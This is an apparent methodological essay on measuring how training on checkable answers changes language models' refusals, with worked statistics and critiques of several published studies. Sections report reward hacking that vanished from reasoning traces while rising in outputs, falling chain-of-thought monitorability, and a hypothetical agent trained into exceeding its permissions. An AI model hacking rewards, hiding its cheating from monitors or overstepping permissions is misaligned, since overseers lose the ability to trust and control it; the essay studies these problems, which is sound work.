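Suppose a chat model and a reasoning model each receive 1,000 harmful requests, with a limit of 2,048 tokens per output. The chat model finishes every answer and complies with 100 requests. The reasoning model would comply with 200 without the limit, but the limit cuts off 600 of its traces, and 80 of the 400 outputs it finishes are harmful. If cut-off outputs count as harmless, the measured rate of harmful compliance is 10% for the chat model and 8% for the reasoning model, whose true rate is 20%.

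Dropping the unfinished traces gives 80/400 = 20%, which is right only because the limit cuts off harmful and harmless outputs equally often in this example. In practice, refusals are usually much shorter than instructions, so a tight limit cuts off more compliant answers than refusals. Unless the 600 unfinished traces are given more tokens, we know only that the rate is between 8% (if none would have ended in a harmful answer) and 68% (if all would have).

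The remedy is to raise the limit until nearly every output finishes, and to report the unfinished ones as a separate category. This also applies to harmless requests, where a careless grader may count a cut-off trace as an over-refusal, and to abstention. In the factual-question test by Tu and colleagues, "not attempted" means that the software could not extract an answer, so a cut-off trace would count the same as "I don't know". They acknowledge that other extraction rules would change the counts.

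### The case for equal budgets

In a position paper, Tu and colleagues argue that many reported gains from RLVR partly reflect an unequal number of attempts. Researchers often report pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries, and use a larger k for the trained model than for its baseline. The trained model may then look better only because it had more attempts. Their proposed minimum standard includes stating the sampling budget of both models, plotting accuracy against k for both with the same decoding settings, and repeating the test with at least three random seeds.

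To show how much the set-up matters, they retested published models with one checker, one family of prompts and an average over 32 single attempts. These are some of the results:

| Model | Test | Published score | Score in the common set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 46.7 | 30.9 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 43.1 | 38.5 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | AIME 2024 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | AMC 2023 | 79.3 | 85.7 |

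The published score was higher in eight of their fourteen comparisons and lower in six, so the original set-ups did not always raise the models' scores. These comparisons cover only models after training, so they show how far a set-up can move a score but not how much of any gain would remain. DeepScaleR's gain on AIME 2024 would shrink from 14.3 points to 9.7 if its starting model still scored 28.8 in the common set-up, but that score might change too. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Tu and colleagues found that seeds and decoding settings alone can shift such scores by 3 to 5 points.

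The same argument applies to alignment, with thinking tokens as the budget, and default settings do not equalise that budget. In Google Cloud's documentation, the default thinking level is high for Gemini 3 Flash, medium for Gemini 3.5 Flash and minimal for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so anyone who compares these models at their defaults is comparing three different amounts of thinking. The amount can vary much more across providers, by about 80-fold in one comparison of moral judgements. The lowest setting does not always turn thinking off, either. Google Cloud describes "minimal" as close to a zero budget.

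With the same cap of 16,000 tokens, a chat model may stop after 300 while a reasoning model uses 12,000, so an equal cap may not equalise thinking length. Forcing the reasoning model to stop after 300 may make it less capable, as closing the trace seems to have done to OpenThinker-32B. A better approach is to run each model at several budgets, such as 0, 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 thinking tokens, record how many it used, and plot harmful compliance against that number. If the two models' curves coincide, the difference at their default settings comes from the amount of thinking. If one curve lies above the other throughout, the weights matter as well.

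### Grading the answer and the trace

Suppose a reasoning model gives harmful answers to 100 of 1,000 requests and writes harmful material in 150 of its traces. Both happen in 80 cases, so 170 outputs are harmful in at least one part. A chat model that also gives 100 harmful answers writes no traces. Grading whole outputs would therefore give a harm rate of 17% for the reasoning model and 10% for the chat model, although both give harmful answers equally often.

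The main comparison should therefore use only the final answers, with a separate rate for traces. How much the 70 harmful traces with harmless answers matter depends on who can read them. Tu and colleagues point out that exposure is greatest for open-weight models and services that return the full trace, and lower where the provider hides it. The 20 harmful answers with harmless traces should also be counted separately, because a monitor that reads only traces would miss them. Trace graders need instructions that distinguish a trace that names a poison while working out why to refuse from one that gives the recipe.

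Researchers use a language model as the judge because programs cannot check most answers in alignment tests. These judges tend to favour longer answers, so AlpacaEval 2 includes a win rate that corrects for length. In safety grading, length can bias the judge in either direction. A longer answer contains more passages to flag, but a long preamble about ethics can make harmful instructions look responsible.

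Any grading error that is more common for one model creates a false difference. Suppose both models give harmful answers 10% of the time and the judge catches 90% of these. It wrongly flags 2% of the chat model's harmless answers and 6% of the reasoning model's, because the latter are longer. The reported rates are

chat model: 0.90 × 10% + 0.02 × 90% = 10.8%

reasoning model: 0.90 × 10% + 0.06 × 90% = 14.4%

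The 3.6-point gap comes entirely from the judge. To find such an error, people need to label a random sample of each model's answers, without knowing which model wrote them, and calculate the judge's error rates separately for each model. An easier check is to add harmless padding to some answers and see whether the judge's grades change.

Tu and colleagues also ask researchers to stress-test the judge by having it score the same answers under several prompt templates or instruction orders, and to publish the spread in scores. If the spread is wider than the difference between the models, that difference has not yet been established. Some researchers take a vote of four classifiers, which helps only insofar as the four make different mistakes.

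### Refusing and being harmless

A model can refuse and still do harm, for example by declining to give instructions and then listing the ingredients "for safety reasons". It can also comply without doing harm, for example by giving a bomb recipe that would never work. Graders that search for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but" mark the first response as safe and the second as harmful.

The distinction matters more than usual for RLVR because this training makes models more capable. Suppose a small model attempts 30% of harmful requests and half its attempts are good enough to be dangerous. After training it still attempts 30%, but now two thirds are good enough. Dangerous answers rise from 15% to 20% of requests, although the refusal rate hasn't changed. Researchers who record only whether an answer is harmful would conclude that the model refuses less often, and they would miss the extra danger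 if they recorded only refusals. The grader should record separately whether the model declined and whether the answer would help someone do harm.

Harmful compliance also has to be interpreted alongside over-refusal. Suppose a chat model refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while a reasoning model refuses 80% and answers 92%. Judged by harmful compliance alone, the reasoning model is twice as bad (20% against 10%), but its over-refusal rate is lower (8% against 20%).

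*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, uses a measure that helps to interpret such a trade. It multiplies a monitor's true positive rate by its true negative rate, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. The equivalent for refusals is the share of harmful requests refused times the share of harmless requests answered. This gives 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 for the chat model and 0.80 × 0.92 ≈ 0.74 for the reasoning model. The two models are about equally good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and the training has mostly made the model more willing to answer. That may still be unacceptable, because one answer about a nerve agent can do more damage than many needless refusals. The product therefore can't replace the two rates. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* measures both kinds of error in its comparison of Gemini's training stages.

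### How far to trust a trace

Traces are useful but imperfect evidence about why a model refused or cheated. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading them can catch far more misbehaviour than watching only actions and outputs. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, also recommend monitoring traces, but warn that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

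Two models' traces may not be equally revealing, which complicates a comparison. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that longer traces are typically easier to monitor. If training makes a model think longer, a monitor may catch more of its cheating even though it cheats no more often than before.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines where such differences come from by following two proxies. The first is how well a model can reason without writing anything down, since a model that needs no written steps can leave them out. This ability improves with some changes of architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model, which means it predicts text better. The second is controllability, the ability to shape what the trace contains, which reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase. OpenAI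 calls both proxies imperfect but concludes that traces will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, already reports lower monitorability than in earlier models.

An earlier OpenAI study, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, found that reinforcement learning had the opposite effect on controllability. It tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks that included an instruction about the trace, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. No frontier model complied more than 15.4% of the time. In a version of Olmo 3 7B trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, the rate fell by more than a factor of ten over the run. The two studies are compatible, since the later one's claim is only that reinforcement learning can increase control.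 But we can't safely assume how a new RLVR run will affect the traces, so the effect has to be measured for the pair of models being compared.

In one Google training run, relying on the model's reasoning traces would have led to the wrong conclusion. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

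If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, from 100 to 126, then silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46 and openly discussed ones fell from 89 to 80. Someone counting only the hacks visible in the traces would report a 10% decline, and someone counting the vocabulary would report a 61% decline, although actual hacking rose by 26%.

The run was small and no production model came from it. However, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the grader, so the penalty is the likely cause. OpenAI also accidentally let graders see the traces of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Some pressure of this kind evidently does little damage, but nobody yet knows how much would be harmful. Training can also improve monitorability.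 In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded traces for being informative about the model's output, which made the traces and outputs more consistent.

Ordinary RLVR does not directly reward or penalise what the reasoning trace says, but DeepSeek-R1's safety reward did. A harmless-looking trace from R1 is therefore weaker evidence of harmless intentions than one from a model trained without such a reward.

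When comparing two models, it makes sense to first count how often the behaviour occurs in their answers and actions, then check how often the trace disclosed it. Google's 11.2% and 36.4% are figures of this kind. An explicit plan to cheat is a good reason to investigate a model, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the model is honest, particularly if the two models were trained differently.

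### A paired test

Once the settings and grading are equal, the remaining question is whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Suppose a developer puts the same 1,000 harmful requests to a model before and after RLVR and gets 70 unsafe answers before and 100 after. These totals leave out something important, which is how many individual requests changed:

| | Safe after | Unsafe after | Total |
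|---|---|---|---|
| Safe before | 870 | 60 | 930 |
| Unsafe before | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Only the 90 requests that changed carry information about the difference. With b = 60 newly unsafe, c = 30 newly safe and n = 1,000,

difference = (b − c) / n = 3.0 points

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(90 − 0.9) / 1,000 ≈ 0.94 points

The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.2 to 4.8 points. McNemar's test, the usual significance test for such data, gives the probability that 90 fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly as 60 to 30. That probability is about 0.2%, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

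If the developer had treated the two sets of answers as unrelated, the standard error would have been √(0.07 × 0.93/1,000 + 0.10 × 0.90/1,000) ≈ 1.25 points, and the interval about 0.6 to 5.4 points. Pairing narrows the interval because some requests are more provocative than others, and comparing answers to the same request removes this variation. Calculating the paired interval requires the results for each request, so researchers should publish these as well as the totals.

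Training may not have caused all 60 changes from refusal to unsafe answer, or all 30 changes in the other direction, because at a temperature above zero a model can change its answer with no training at all. If 100 of the requests each have a 30% chance of an unsafe answer, two runs of the same model will on average produce 100 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 21 newly unsafe answers and 21 newly safe ones. Running the starting model twice shows the size of this random variation. Taking several samples per request reduces it, but the analysis should average them within each request before comparing across requests, because ten answers to each of 100 requests are less informative than answers to 1,000 different ones. The same applies to a test set that contains ten rewordings of each request.

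### Showing that nothing changed

A smaller version of the same study might use 100 requests and find six newly unsafe and three newly safe. The difference is again 3.0 points, but the interval now runs from about −2.9 to 8.9. It includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant, but any study can produce a non-significant result if it is small enough. A paper might report that RLVR "did not affect safety" even though the data are also compatible with harmful compliance rising by almost nine points.

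To show that two models are equally safe, researchers have to choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and show that the real difference is smaller. They must set the margin before seeing the results, or they will tend to choose one that fits them. The standard procedure runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

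Say another run gives 30 newly unsafe and 25 newly safe answers out of 1,000. The difference is 0.5 points, the standard error is 0.74, and the 90% interval is −0.7 to 1.7. The models count as equivalent if the margin is 2 points, but if it is 1 point the study is inconclusive, since it has shown neither a difference nor equivalence.

The margin should depend on the consequences of a difference that size. If a service receives 50,000 harmful requests a month, a margin of 2 percentage points allows up to 1,000 more harmful answers, and the operator has to decide whether that is tolerable. The starting rate matters too, as 2 points would triple a rate of 1% but add less than a third to a rate of 7%. The margin should be tighter for requests about weapons than for requests for song lyrics, and weapons requests probably need a separate test. If only an increase in harmful answers would matter,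 checking the upper end of the interval is enough.

Tight margins are expensive. The number of requests for an 80% chance of showing equivalence, when the models really are equal, is roughly

n ≈ 8.6 × (share of requests that change) / margin²

If 5.5% of requests change, a 2-point margin requires about 1,200 requests and a 1-point margin about 4,700. Many published test sets are too small for either margin, including DeepSeek's in-house set of 1,120 questions.

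### One training run is one sample

The interval of 1.2 to 4.8 points describes one pair of models. It accounts for variation between requests, but not between training runs. Reinforcement learning depends heavily on chance, including the order of the problems and which early attempts succeed, so two runs with the same recipe can produce models that behave differently.

For a claim about the recipe, the uncertainty has two parts:

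variance of the average effect ≈ (variance between runs) / (number of runs) + (variance from the requests) / (number of requests)

More requests shrink only the second part. Suppose the developer repeats the training twice with new random seeds, and the three runs change harmful compliance by +3.0, +1.1 and −0.5 points. The average is 1.2 points, with a 95% interval of about −3.2 to 5.6 if each run is treated as one observation. The first model did become less safe on these requests, but the three runs together do not show that the recipe makes models less safe, however many requests each model is tested on.

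The three seeds that Tu and colleagues ask for have to be three separate training runs, because sampling more answers from one set of weights doesn't show how much results vary between runs. Repeating the training multiplies its cost, and few groups can afford that for large models. A buyer assessing one particular model doesn't need the extra runs, because they will use that model. But a comparison of DeepScaleR with its starting model measures the effect of a single training run, however many requests it uses.

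## Testing refusals before and after training on checkable answers

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) put harmful requests to models before and after six RLVR runs. They also argued mathematically that refusals should not change, and concluded that RLVR has a negligible effect on safety. But their argument leaves out the main way refusals could erode, and in their results the models that had learned to refuse gave harmful answers slightly more often after RLVR.

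### The argument that safety should hold

In Cho and colleagues' analysis, the model first picks a path r, a general pattern of response, and then writes its tokens along that path. Training can change how often the model picks each path, but not the path's chance of success, g(r), or its chance of being safe, s(r). This is a strong assumption because it fails if the model gets better at carrying out a given kind of solution.

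For a single prompt, the RLVR objective is the average success minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. If q is any distribution over paths and p_ref is the starting model's, the objective is

F(q) = Σ q(r) g(r) − β Σ q(r) log( q(r) / p_ref(r) )

Now define a weight w(r) = exp(g(r)/β), let Z be the average weight under the starting model, and consider the distribution

p*(r) = p_ref(r) · w(r) / Z

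Since g(r) = β log w(r), the objective rearranges to F(q) = β log Z − β · KL(q ‖ p*). Only the last term depends on q, and it reaches its maximum of zero when q = p*, so the policy p* maximizes the objective. This policy follows the same paths as the starting model but takes the successful ones more often.

The safety of this optimal policy is E[s·w] / E[w], with both averages taken under the starting model. Subtracting the original safety, E[s], gives

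change in safety = Cov(s, w) / E[w]

Cho and colleagues state this as an upper bound on the size of the change, though their proof establishes an equality. If safety and success are independent, the covariance is zero and safety does not change. They expect this to hold when the reward is zero outside the target task. For example, a mathematics checker would give zero to every response to a request for a bomb recipe, so every path would have the same weight.

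A small example shows what happens without independence. Suppose a coding agent has a task to finish and limited permissions, and can take one of three paths. With β = 0.5:

| Path | Probability before | Chance of success | Safe? | Weight | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works within its permissions | 0.50 | 0.5 | Yes | 2.72 | 0.43 |
| Exceeds its permissions | 0.20 | 1.0 | No | 7.39 | 0.47 |
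| Gives up | 0.30 | 0.0 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The average weight is 3.14 and the covariance of safety with the weight is −0.85, so safety changes by −0.85 / 3.14 = −0.27, from 80% to 53%. If all three paths had been equally successful, safety would have stayed at 80%.

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) found a similar effect on tasks where a model could gain by breaking stated requirements. Before training, the model completed the task safely under restricted permission in 72.9% of attempts. After training on the task reward alone, it did so in 25.0%. Subtracting a penalty for violations from the reward raised the rate to 91.7%, so the damage came from what the checker rewarded, not from reinforcement learning itself.

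### Where the argument falls short

The example's β of 0.5 is far larger than the values in real training. Cho and colleagues used 0.0001 for their 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for the 32-billion one. At 0.0001, a path that succeeds just one percentage point more often than another gets a weight larger by a factor of

exp(0.01 / 0.0001) = e^100 ≈ 2.7 × 10^43

Even a path that the starting model takes once in a billion attempts would dominate if it succeeded about 0.2 points more often than the rest. The optimal policy therefore almost always takes the most successful path for each prompt, and is as safe as that path. In the coding example, safety would fall from 80% to practically zero. At β = 0.001 the factor is e^10, or about 22,000, which is still a weak restraint.

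For prompts where independence fails, Cho and colleagues offer a second result, a worst-case bound:

|change in safety| ≤ √χ², where χ² = E[ (p*(r)/p_ref(r) − 1)² ]

In the example with β = 0.5, the bound is 0.72 and the actual change is 0.27. With a very small β, the policy puts all its probability on the path that exceeds the agent's permissions, which started at 0.2. Then χ² = 1/0.2 − 1 = 4 and the bound is 2. Safety is a probability and can't change by more than 1, so this bound rules out nothing. The same happens at very small β whenever the path that ends up with all the probability started below one half.

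The trained models didn't necessarily go to such extremes, because they almost certainly never came near the optimum. The team stopped training early, and the 32-billion-parameter chat model's score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. Short training probably did more than the KL penalty to keep this model close to its starting point. If so, the theorem, which describes the optimum, doesn't explain the model's safety.

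The most serious gap in the argument is that it treats each prompt separately. RLVR computes both the reward and the KL penalty on training questions, here mathematics problems or programming tasks. If a model stored a separate distribution for every prompt, training on mathematics would not change its response to a harmful request, whatever the value of β. But real models use the same weights for all prompts, so a habit of attempting every problem could spread to harmful requests, and a covariance computed within a single prompt cannot capture this.

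### Six runs and a pooled result

Cho and colleagues tested six models trained with RLVR, three of their own and three that other groups had released. All six started from Qwen2.5 models, three from chat models, one from a general base model and two from a mathematics base model. For comparison, they also tested two SFT models, OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B.

The 1,418 test prompts came from five sets. The largest was a sample of 1,000 from BeaverTails, a broad collection of harmful prompts. The others covered hate speech (178 prompts), physical safety (100), harmful questions (100) and controversial topics (40). One grader scored each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 4. Another, the HarmBench classifier, labeled each answer as harmful compliance or not, and these labels were used to calculate a harmful compliance rate.

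Across the six RLVR pairs, the rate fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points (95% interval: 2.3 to 4.1). Across the two SFT pairs, it rose by 24.75 points. The scores moved in the same directions, falling by 0.019 for RLVR and rising by 0.828 for SFT.

The significance tests support the claim that RLVR maintains safety less strongly than they appear to. Cho and colleagues tested only for an increase in harm and cited the high p-values, 0.971 for the score and 1.000 for the rate, as support. A high p-value in such a test shows only that the pooled data contain no sign of an increase. The interval also leaves out variation between runs. If each of the six runs counts as one observation, the average is still about −3 points, but the interval is roughly −13 to +7.

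### The same results by starting model

The published table gives a harmful rate for every model on each of the five sets, so we can look at each pair separately. In the last column below, each prompt counts equally.

| Starting model | RLVR run | Harmful on BeaverTails, before | After | Change over all 1,418 prompts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (chat) | Mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% | +4.0 |
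| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (chat) | Mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (chat) | Code | 14.3% | 14.9% | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (general base) | Mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (mathematics base) | Mathematics, with GRPO | 62.6% | 52.6% | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (mathematics base) | Mathematics, with REINFORCE++ | 62.6% | 38.0% | −20.4 |

Harmful compliance rose in four of the six pairs, including all three that started from a chat model. It fell only in the two that started from the mathematics base model, which never had chat training. The rises average 2.4 points and the falls 14.6, which makes the overall average negative. Falls that large would cancel out the rises even if only one pair in seven started from a mathematics base model. The overall average therefore does not describe any particular model, and it depends on how many pairs of each kind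 the study happened to include.

The mathematics models may not have learned to refuse, either. The REINFORCE++ run cut the harmful rate on BeaverTails by almost 25 points, but the average harmfulness score only fell from 2.90 to 2.76 on the four-point scale. The HarmBench classifier doesn't count vague or very short answers as harmful, so the model may have kept trying to comply and done it badly. Reading a sample of the answers would show whether it did.

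Cho and colleagues also list Qwen2.5-Math-7B as this model's starting model, but their table of reasoning scores places it under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, is 66.2%, close to the mathematics base model's 65.6% and far from the chat model's 91.4%. The pooled average is also correct only if the mathematics model was the starting model. If it was the chat model instead, the BeaverTails figure would have risen from 14.3% to 38.0%, which would overturn the paper's conclusion.

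On BeaverTails, the 32-billion-parameter chat model's rate of harmful answers rose by 5.8 points, an increase of more than half. An interval calculated from the published totals runs from about 2.9 to 8.7 points. The other grader's average score also rose, from 1.09 to 1.35, so the change in this model is real. But the other four sets show no such pattern. For example, the rate stayed at 6.7% on hate speech, fell from 16% to 14% on physical safety and rose from 10% to 12% on harmful questions.

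The evidence from the smaller chat model is weaker. Its increase on BeaverTails was 2.8 points after mathematics training, with an interval of about −0.4 to 6.0. After code training, the increase was 0.6 points and the harmfulness score fell from 1.45 to 1.20.

### What survives of the paper's conclusion

Cho and colleagues are right that these RLVR models lost much less of their caution than the SFT models. RLVR raised harmful compliance by 4.0 points over the five sets, while SFT raised it by 15.2 points for OpenThinker and 34.3 for s1.1. All these models started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so the comparison avoids the differences in starting model that distort the pooled average.

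They also learned much less. These are scores for the same four models on MATH500 and AIME 2024:

| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Change in harmful compliance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 81.6% | 13.3% | – |
| After RLVR | 82.2% | 16.7% | +4.0 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 93.2% | 60.0% | +15.2 |
| s1.1-32B | 91.6% | 53.3% | +34.3 |

On AIME 2024, the RLVR model gained one problem, while OpenThinker gained 14. The smaller chat model gained two AIME problems after mathematics training but lost a point on both GSM8K and MATH500. A run that barely changes a model's mathematics scores is a poor test of whether RLVR changes anything else. A fairer test would continue RLVR until the model matched OpenThinker's mathematics score and then compare refusals. The model might reach that score with few lost refusals, or it might lose more as training continues.

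RLVR did produce large gains in the general base model, but that model had less refusal behaviour to lose. Its score rose from 64.6% to 78.2% on MATH500 and from almost zero to 15.6% on AIME, while its harmful compliance rose by 2.6 points.

The test format is another limitation. Each prompt had a bare label for the user, the request, a label for the assistant and the words "Let's think step by step." Both models in a pair received the same text, but it followed the format of the RLVR training prompts rather than the Qwen chat template, so the results may overstate or understate the change that ordinary users would see. Cho and colleagues found that dropping the "step by step" phrase changed the trained 32-billion-parameter model's harmfulness scores. They did not measure over-refusal, since every test set consisted of harmful prompts.

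### Safety scores at each training stage

Two open projects from the Allen Institute for AI provide evidence from longer and more elaborate training recipes. *Tülu 3* reports an average over six safety tests before and after its RLVR stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) does the same for its reasoning models, called Think. For its chat models, called Instruct, it reports the scores on each test, from which the same average can be calculated. Higher scores are safer, and two of the tests also penalise refusing harmless requests.

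| Model | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 87.2 | 85.5 | −1.7 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 89.0 | 88.3 | −0.7 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 85.5 | 86.7 | +1.2 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 90.0 | 87.6 | −2.4 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 89.0 | 89.5 | +0.5 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 67.7 | 70.7 | +3.0 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 65.3 | 68.8 | +3.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 65.3 | 83.6 | +18.3 |

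Safety scores changed by less than three points in the five chat models, with no consistent direction. They rose in the reasoning models, in one case by a lot. There is no sign of a general collapse in refusals, even though the Olmo team removed the KL penalty.

Not all of this is evidence about RLVR, because the Olmo reinforcement learning stage mixed checkable tasks with general chat, for which another language model judged answer quality. Chat made up about 20% of the prompts for the Think models and 29% for the Instruct models. Some of the chat prompts came from Tülu 3's SFT data, which includes safety examples, so the judge may have rewarded some refusals directly. The Tülu 3 runs are closer to pure RLVR but involved much less training.

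The published scores may also reflect some selection. During the Tülu 3 project, some runs of the 8B model scored higher on GSM8K or following instructions but tended to do worse on other measures. The Olmo team ran the six safety tests during development. Developers release the run they like best overall, so a run that badly damaged refusals would be less likely to appear in such a table.

The averages hide a difference between plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Olmo 3 Instruct 7B scored 94.3 before reinforcement learning and 94.9 after on HarmBench, which mostly consists of plain requests. But its refusals fell from 82.9% to 75.2% on "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, from 85.2% to 79.2% on a set covering 13 kinds of attack, and from 72.5% to 69.1% on the harmful part of WildJailbreak. All three drops are a little over twice their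 standard error. In the 32B Instruct model, however, WildJailbreak refusals rose from 51.5% to 60.5%, and refusals on the other two jailbreak sets barely changed.

The jump in Olmo 3.1 Think 32B came from continuing the same run from 750 steps to 2,300. At 750 steps, the model had trained on roughly 96,000 prompts, close to the total of about 90,000 for Think 7B, and the two models had nearly equal safety gains. The larger gain therefore seems to need longer training. Between the two checkpoints, refusals of harmful WildJailbreak prompts rose from 25.6% to 71.7%, while the share of harmless prompts in the same style that the model answered fell from 99.7% to 92.3%. The product of harmful prompts refused and harmless ones answered still rose from 0.26 to 0.66, so the model got much better at telling them apart. Ettinger and colleagues don't isolate a cause, and determining whether the checkable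 tasks contributed would require a run without the judged chat.

### An outside test of the Olmo checkpoints

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) independently tested the 7B Olmo 3 checkpoints in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They used 436 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, both public sets, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge whether each final answer was unsafe.

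| Checkpoint | Unsafe on SORRY-Bench | Unsafe on AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct after DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| Instruct after reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think after DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| Think after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Reinforcement learning made the Think model somewhat safer on both sets, in line with the Olmo team's own scores. The Instruct model improved by 1.4 points on SORRY-Bench and got worse by 0.9 on AILuminate, which is close to no change. When Latif and colleagues ran the Instruct SFT checkpoint twice with the same settings, the two runs differed by 0.9 and 0.6 points, even though the software was supposed to pick the most probable token every time.

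DPO was the stage that consistently made these models less safe. On AILuminate, the Instruct model's unsafe answers rose by 5.0 points between SFT and the final version, and DPO accounts for 4.1 of those points.

Latif and colleagues also tested five models that the Olmo team had trained by reinforcement learning directly from the 7B base model, each on different tasks. On SORRY-Bench, the base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of requests. The rate was 35.1% after training on mathematics, 25.7% after code, 10.3% after precise instruction-following, 55.7% after general tasks and 20.2% after a mixture. The five models ranked in the same order on AILuminate, but there the mathematics model was slightly less safe than the base model, with 39.2% unsafe answers against 35.4%.

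Latif and colleagues gave the base model a plain text prompt and the trained models a chat template, so comparisons between the base model and the trained models are unreliable. Comparisons among the trained models are more reliable, and their results differ by as much as 45 points even though they started from the same base model. The subject of the training evidently matters a great deal when a model starts without chat training. In chat models, Cho and colleagues found only a small difference between training on mathematics and training on code.

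The two sets of evidence suggest that how refusals change depends more on the starting model than on RLVR itself. Models that began with few refusals, such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the Olmo Think models, mostly became safer. Models that already refused most harmful requests held steady or lost a few points, except for Tülu 3 405B and Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B, which gained slightly. A model that refuses nearly everything harmful has much more room to get worse than to improve, so some of this pattern would appear even if training changed refusals at random.

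## Checking a broad audit of three training routes

Kini and colleagues tested a wider range of behaviour than refusals, comparing ten reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with five chat models. They came to a much gloomier conclusion, that turning a chat model into a reasoning model does not preserve its alignment by default. Their results support a narrower claim, because most of the ten reasoning models never started from a chat model, and the one pair that isolates the effect of RLVR shows little change on most measures.

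### Six measures and three routes

The audit sorts the reasoning models by how they learned to reason. The SFT route has three s1.1 models, which learned by imitating written-out reasoning. The GRPO route has DeepScaleR and two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. The distillation route has four of the smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's text. The stereotyping test used a slightly different list of models.

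Kini and colleagues scored only the final outputs, on six kinds of behaviour:

- **Toxicity.** The model continues 1,200 offensive sentence openings, and Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, rates the result. The system prompt is neutral, asks for offensive language or forbids it.
- **Stereotyping.** The model says whether it agrees with statements such as "Rich people are smelly", and a language model judges the response.
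- **Ethics.** The model labels everyday actions "wrong" or "not wrong".
- **Privacy.** The prompt contains people's email addresses, passwords and similar data, and then asks for one of them. Some versions first show three examples of giving out such data, or three of refusing.
- **Factual questions.** These concern news from 2023 and from late 2025. The second group is too recent for any of the models, so the right response is to admit ignorance.
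- **Harmful requests.** These come from a set called HADES.

The table gives averages by route, in percent. The GRPO privacy figures are averages of the scores that the paper lists for each model.

| Measure | Chat models | SFT | GRPO | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral system prompt | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
| Stereotyped responses, neutral system prompt | 4.9 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 10.5 |
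| Refusals of short ethics questions | 0.5 | 82.7 | 15.8 | 32.0 |
| Private data leaked after examples of leaking | 96.5 | 88.2 | 81.3 | 49.7 |
| Private data leaked after examples of refusing | 22.4 | 82.7 | 14.0 | 5.1 |

Some measures improved or held steady. The distilled models leaked much less private data than the chat models, and the SFT models were no more prone to stereotypes under a neutral prompt. Part of the privacy gain may come from incompetence, though. When shown examples of leaking, the distilled models leaked the data 49.7% of the time and refused only 14.6% of the time. In the remaining 36% of cases they did neither, perhaps because they failed to copy the right item. The result with examples of refusing is more convincing, because the distilled models refused 86% of requests and the chat models refused 76%.

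### A headline built from different models

The paper's summary figure shows mathematics scores rising and all six trustworthiness scores falling, but no single model or route has that profile. The harmful-request score, which falls from 80% to 20%, comes from the distilled models, the only route tested on those requests. For the other five measures, which had a choice of routes, the figure uses the route with the worst score. That was GRPO for stereotyping and SFT for the other four. If the figure had used the distilled models for privacy, it would have shown that score rising from 77.6 to 94.9.

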